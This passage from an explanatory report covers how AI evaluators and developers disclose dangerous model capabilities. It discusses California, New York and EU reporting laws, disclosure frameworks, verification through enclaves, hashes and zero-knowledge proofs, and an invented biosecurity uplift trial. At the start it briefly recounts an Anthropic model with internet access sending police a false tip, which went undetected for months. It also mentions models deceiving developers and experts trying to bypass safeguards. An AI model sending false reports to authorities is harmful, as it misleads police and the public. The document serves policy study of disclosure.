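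This delay concerned an incident, and the usual arguments for secrecy don't apply. Telling the police that a tip was false would not have helped an attacker or a competitor, and the police were the ones who could act on the information, by discarding the tip. A better publication policy could have shortened only the last three weeks of the delay. To shorten the first two months, Anthropic would have needed to monitor its own tests more closely.

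The incident was minor, but it exposed a weakness in how Anthropic supervised models with internet access. When a company is slow to detect such problems, its warnings are delayed even if it wants to be open.

### What the law requires

Two American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report on risk. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission could start enforcing them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

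The table summarises the main duties as enacted. The EU deadlines given in days come from a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act.

| Law | What developers report | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk, with the results | The public | By the release of a new model |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of risk from models used inside the company | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
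| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred |
| EU AI Act and code | Full safety report on each model | EU AI Office | By the release of a new model |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incidents | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

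California's fullest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU's strictest rules cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Under the code, companies publish only a summary of their safety report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce such risks.

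None of these laws requires companies to publish their test questions, transcripts or full elicitation methods. A developer could comply with California's rules and still score poorly on STREAM. California also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. This resembles the arrangement between METR and Anthropic, which at least let readers know that something was missing.

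The false tip in Philadelphia would almost certainly not have counted as a critical safety incident under California law. The law's definition covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's rules also concern serious harm. Even if the tip had qualified, California's 15-day reporting period would have started only when Anthropic discovered it, so the law would not have penalised the first two months.

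Much of the required information goes to officials, not the public. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of companies and civil society groups, criticises this in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), arguing that private disclosure can't create trust by itself. Officials acting on a private report may be enough to get a weakness fixed. But California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Residents may therefore learn that an incident occurred but not which company was responsible.

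## How an evaluator could decide what to publish

Someone who finds a software bug usually knows who can fix it, but someone who finds that an AI model can help with a biological weapon may not, because that ability is often a side effect of something useful. A model that can explain laboratory work to a student or a vaccine researcher can also explain it to an attacker, and its developer may be unable to remove the harmful help without losing the useful help.

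### Why a capability is harder to fix than a bug

The remedy may have to come from outside the model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) lists steps that different parties could take. A developer can restrict who uses the model, a company that rents out computing power can refuse to host it, and DNA companies can improve their screening. None of them controls the whole risk, so a report that reaches only the developer may leave most of the possible repairs undone.

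A trick for getting round a model's safeguards is more like a bug, since the developer can block it on its own servers. But the model still has the capability afterwards, and another trick may get the model to use it.

Other models also catch up. A bug often affects only one program, but models of similar strength tend to have similar skills. In an invented example about an AI tool for biological design, O'Brien and colleagues assume that many more groups could build something similar within 6 to 12 months. In that case, fixing the first model would give less than a year of protection. If the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, a fix wouldn't give even that, because nobody can recall the copies.

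Several experts told O'Brien's group that small improvements in capability could add up to a serious danger without any single one causing concern. Vague categories make this worse, since one official might take a "high" risk to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000. An evaluator who chooses a threshold before testing has less room to reinterpret an awkward result.

### Existing proposals

RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, wrote a procedure for deciding what to release from its own research. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes 26 questions about what harm a result could do, who could use it, and what benefits the world would lose if it went unpublished. Researchers answer 10 of them with the project proposal and the other 16 within about eight weeks of starting. They answer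 all 26 again before publication, in case the work turned up something unexpected.

The researchers also score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid combines the scores into a recommendation. The lowest-risk projects can proceed without restrictions. For riskier projects, researchers may publish the results without methods or sensitive data, or share them only with people who need to know. For example, a study that scored 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences would be published without its methods. RAND would not do the highest-risk research.

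The grid works badly for unlikely disasters, as Atanda and colleagues acknowledge, because it can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box. If the disaster would kill 100,000 people, the expected death toll is 10 at the lower chance and 1,000 at the higher. RAND's managers can ask an independent board for advice but make the final decision. The team tested the questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND projects, which can show that the forms are usable but not that the decisions are right.

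After interviewing 66 experts, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that anyone who finds a dangerous capability should report it to a single US government office, which would pass serious reports to the agencies and companies able to respond. They estimated that the office would cost about $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Their plan built partly on reporting rules in an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

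They also explain why such reports might never arrive. Companies fear that officials will leak their secrets. Many evaluators have signed non-disclosure agreements, and in 2024 they had no whistleblower protection. An evaluator might commit a crime by confirming a result, for example by making an illegal drug to show that a model's design works.

Other researchers want a system for disclosing AI flaws of every kind, from racial bias to failed safeguards. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) called for a process to decide which reports describe real flaws. In 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a standard report form, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a centre to coordinate disclosure between companies, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). Companies would need to coordinate because a flaw in one model often exists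 in others with similar training data or design.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accept anonymous reports, and eight share reports with other organisations. The forms have between 7 and 53 boxes. The paper's own form requires six answers and can address one report to many recipients. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say that reporting to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more, although in July their demonstration site could deliver reports to only a few.

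Sending one report everywhere makes sense for a biased or unreliable answer. For a dangerous capability, every extra recipient increases the risk of a leak, so an evaluator would do better to use the form's download option and send the report privately.

### The cases for openness and restraint

Longpre told Stanford HAI that outsiders who find a flaw either email the developer and never hear back or shame the company on social media, and neither reliably gets the flaw fixed. Longpre added that software companies once didn't want to hear about security bugs either, but "we learned that sunlight is the best disinfectant".

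Supporters of openness also point out that other people can correct published work. The lack of such checking is a serious concern in AI testing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analysed about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. A single unchecked score is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous or safe.

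People who favour restraint answer that defences take time to build. O'Brien and colleagues argue that countermeasures arrive in time only if attackers don't yet know about the capability or can't get a model that has it, so the first reports should go to a small group. Atanda and colleagues warn that open publication can provide a blueprint, and say that al-Qaeda used journal articles to set up a laboratory and begin growing anthrax. Leitenberg saw no sign of laboratory work in the group's captured papers, which weakens this example.

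An evaluator can limit what it publishes without shutting researchers out. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends stricter checks on users of riskier tools, using criteria that are public and fair to legitimate scientists.

Much of the disagreement is about how long a secret will last and whether anyone will use the time. For example, six months of silence about a gap in DNA companies' screening has little value unless the companies spend it improving that screening.

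### Six questions

An evaluator could work through the questions below in order. Each relies on a different kind of evidence.

| Question | Evidence | Answer that favours telling more people |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reduce the risk? | Case histories of similar repairs, and what each party could change | Many people must act, or the repair needs public money |
| Do they know, and are they acting? | Dated replies, a repair plan and a repeat of the test | They know but have done little |
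| How soon will others find it? | Counts of duplicate reports, and the same test on other models | Within weeks or months |
| What does each level of detail add for defenders and attackers? | Experiments with draft statements, and comparison with public sources | Defenders need it and attackers gain little |
| Who benefits from silence? | Contracts, funding, launch dates and testimony about who asked for each omission | Mainly the people asking for it |
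| When will the evaluator review the decision? | A written date and a list of events that would bring it forward | The date has passed or the secret is out |

The questions about who can act come first because a private report to those people is almost always useful and leaves the other choices open. But telling them is not enough. The Pentagon knew about its unsafe bombs for years before it acted.

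An evaluator can roughly estimate by experiment how soon others will find a capability, which gives the exposure model a better input than a guess. A second team, told only the general subject, could spend up to two weeks looking for the same result. If the team finds it in two days, a plan that depends on a year of secrecy is unrealistic. Failure is less informative, because attackers may have more time or better ideas.

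The evaluator can test each detail in a similar way, by asking defenders what they would do differently if they knew it. If the answer is nothing, the evaluator can leave it out of the defenders' version. Trusted experts can take the attacker's role and check whether a draft of the public statement saves them any work.

Someone who benefits from silence may still be right that publication is dangerous, so their interest doesn't determine what to publish. It is a reason to have someone else check their argument.

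### Checking a claim without seeing the method

If an evaluator withholds the method, readers need another reason to believe the result. The simplest solution is to have an independent reviewer see everything and publish a verdict. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only non-American body with access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos. Within a week, it published a warning that the model could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. The public learned of this dangerous capability from a source other than the company selling the model.

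This kind of review depends on the developer's cooperation. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could presumably withdraw. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and saw far more evidence than the public did, but readers still had to trust its judgement.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. They may not want a developer to see their test questions, and a government's questions may be classified. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially badly.

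A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, may help because it can run a test while hiding the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the hardware also sign the result, which would then go into a public register. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial in which AISI and Anthropic used an enclave to test GPT-2, an old public model, on a public set of biology questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. An enclave can show that a particular model got a particular score, but not that the questions were good.

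Tiered access lets more people look for mistakes. An evaluator could deposit transcripts with a third party, as the Paraphrase Project did with its sensitive data, though someone has to pay for the vetting and decide who qualifies for access.

An evaluator can commit to a result before releasing it by publishing a hash of it. Anthropic's dashboard listed 7,349 hashes for software flaws on 2 November 2026. If the company withdraws an entry, the hash and date stay on the list, so it can't quietly erase a mistaken claim. An evaluator could publish a hash of the questions and danger threshold before a test, and a hash of the full report afterwards. Each hashed document must include a long random string. Otherwise, a reader could compute the hashes of "the model passed" and "the model failed" and see which one matches.

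Cryptographic proofs are the most ambitious method. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program gave a certain result without revealing the program's inputs. For example, someone could prove that two secret numbers add up to 5 without revealing whether they are 1 and 4 or 2 and 3.

Google used such a proof in March 2026. Its researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects most cryptocurrencies with far fewer computing resources. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explain that they wanted to warn people without giving attackers instructions. They also worried that unsupported claims could damage confidence in a currency, and a proof would show that theirs was sound. Google therefore published an estimate of the resources an attack would need and a proof that its secret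 design worked.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited mistakes in the code behind Google's proof to make Google's software accept a false proof of an even better result. Google corrected the code, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Anyone relying on such a proof has to trust the software instead of the scientists, and Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published its checking program.

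The secret lasted about two months. A French researcher, André Schrottenloher, used the Google team's earlier papers to work out a similar, slightly better design. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney, who had made the original discovery, concluded that the team should simply have published. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, reveals that it can be solved, and shows criminals whom to threaten.

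Gidney's argument applies to dangerous capabilities too, but that case was unusual because losing the secret did no immediate harm. Nobody yet had a quantum computer able to carry out the attack. If the secret were a biological method that someone could use today, losing it after two months would be much worse.

Zero-knowledge proofs are also of little use for testing large AI models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that they still take too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. Even a proof that took little computation could cover only a calculation, such as a test score, so an experiment would still be needed to find out whether a novice can follow the model's advice in a laboratory.

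### An invented case

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator gives 60 people with no laboratory training a harmless task that stands in for one stage of work with a dangerous pathogen. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use a new AI model that runs on its developer's servers. Six of the 30 people without the model complete the task, compared with 18 of the 30 who have it.

The evaluator decided beforehand that an increase of 20 percentage points would count as substantial help. The observed increase is 40 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 63, so the model's help very probably exceeds the threshold. The trial doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon, because an attacker would also have to complete other stages.

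The evaluator restricts access to the transcripts and publishes a hash of its report. It does this for every test, including those that find nothing, so that publishing a hash doesn't reveal that a test had alarming results. It then reports its findings to the people who can act on them.

| Audience | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full report and transcripts | Day 1 |
| Government AI institute | Full report, for independent checking | Day 1 |
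| Developers of similar models | Enough of the test to check their own models | Day 7 |
| DNA companies | What to look for in orders, without the transcripts | Day 14 |
| Public | Size of the effect, progress on the fix and what is missing | Day 45 |

The developer tightens its safeguards by day 30. Experts spend the next two weeks trying to bypass them and fail. Repeating the trial with new volunteers would take months, so the public statement says that the trial has not yet been repeated.

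The evaluator also runs the test questions on other models. None of the downloadable models helps much, but they have recently been about nine months behind the best commercial ones. The developer's safeguards can therefore be the main protection for about nine months, after which it will have to come from DNA screening and other defences outside the model.

Suppose DNA companies would need 12 months to improve their screening with their own money but six with government funding, and that officials can't get the funding without explaining the danger publicly. If the evaluator stays silent, the new screening will be ready three months after the downloadable model is released. If the evaluator speaks on day 45, the screening will be ready after about seven and a half months, about six weeks before the model. This assumes that officials provide the money at once, and a delay could easily eliminate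 that margin.

In the public statement, the evaluator names the model and gives both success rates, the threshold and the state of the safeguards. It also says that the task was a harmless stand-in and that the government institute has checked the full evidence. It leaves out the task, the prompts and the model's answers, and explains that this is to prevent misuse. It promises to review these omissions in six months, or sooner if the details leak or a downloadable model gives similar help.

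Different answers would lead to a different statement. If 17 of the 30 people using only the internet had completed the task, the model would have provided almost no extra help. The evaluator could then publish that reassuring result immediately, though the task might still be too sensitive to describe. If a second team had found the same capability within two days, the evaluator would have reason to warn the other developers and DNA companies on day 1.

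The decision would be hardest if the developer had already released the model's weights. No safeguard on the model could then protect the public, and naming it would tell attackers which one to download. The evaluator should warn DNA companies and health officials at once, and might leave the name out of its first public statement while they prepare. Omitting the name would make the claim harder to check, and would protect little if anyone could identify the model by testing the few strongest ones.

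### When the developer wants less said

Now suppose the developer is about to launch a new version. It asks the evaluator to replace the success rates with the phrase "some additional assistance" and to wait until after the launch to publish.

The rates contain no steps an attacker could follow, and defenders need them to judge how serious the problem is, so there is little security reason to remove them. The delay could be justified if the safeguards aren't ready. A reviewer can test that explanation by asking whether publication would move up if the fix came early. If publication would still wait until the week after the launch, the reason is commercial.

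The evaluator may also be tempted to stay silent to win another contract from the developer, or to make an alarming announcement to get attention from donors and journalists. A reviewer paid by neither the developer nor the evaluator should therefore see the full report and be free to publish any disagreement. The parties can agree on this much more easily before the test, when nobody knows which result they will want to hide. The contract should also let the evaluator warn the government and say publicly when the developer has removed something.

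### When the developer doesn't answer

If the developer hasn't replied by day 14, the evaluator can try other contacts and ask the government institute to help. O'Brien and colleagues likewise suggest that researchers should be able to go directly to officials when a company fails to pass on a report. By day 30 the evaluator can also tell the company that hosts the model, which may be able to restrict it without the developer's help.

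Publishing the method after a missed deadline, as Google Project Zero does with software flaws, would be reckless here because most people at risk have no influence over the developer and no patch to install. The evaluator should instead keep the method private and, after each missed deadline, tell more people who can act. On day 45, it could state publicly that the model gave novices substantial help and that the developer, told on day 1, has not replied.

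Publicly naming a vulnerable model before it is fixed is risky, even though publicity may speed up the fix. As an invented example, suppose the chance of serious misuse is 1% a month while the finding is secret and 2% a month once it is public. If publicity gets the model fixed in two months instead of 12, the total chance of misuse falls from about 11% to 4%. If the developer ignores the publicity and still takes 12 months, the total chance rises to about 21%.

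The decision therefore depends on whether the developer is likely to respond to pressure. A company with customers, investors and a regulator probably will, but an anonymous group that has put a model's weights online probably won't. In that case, the evaluator would do more good by helping DNA companies and health officials prepare before it names the model.
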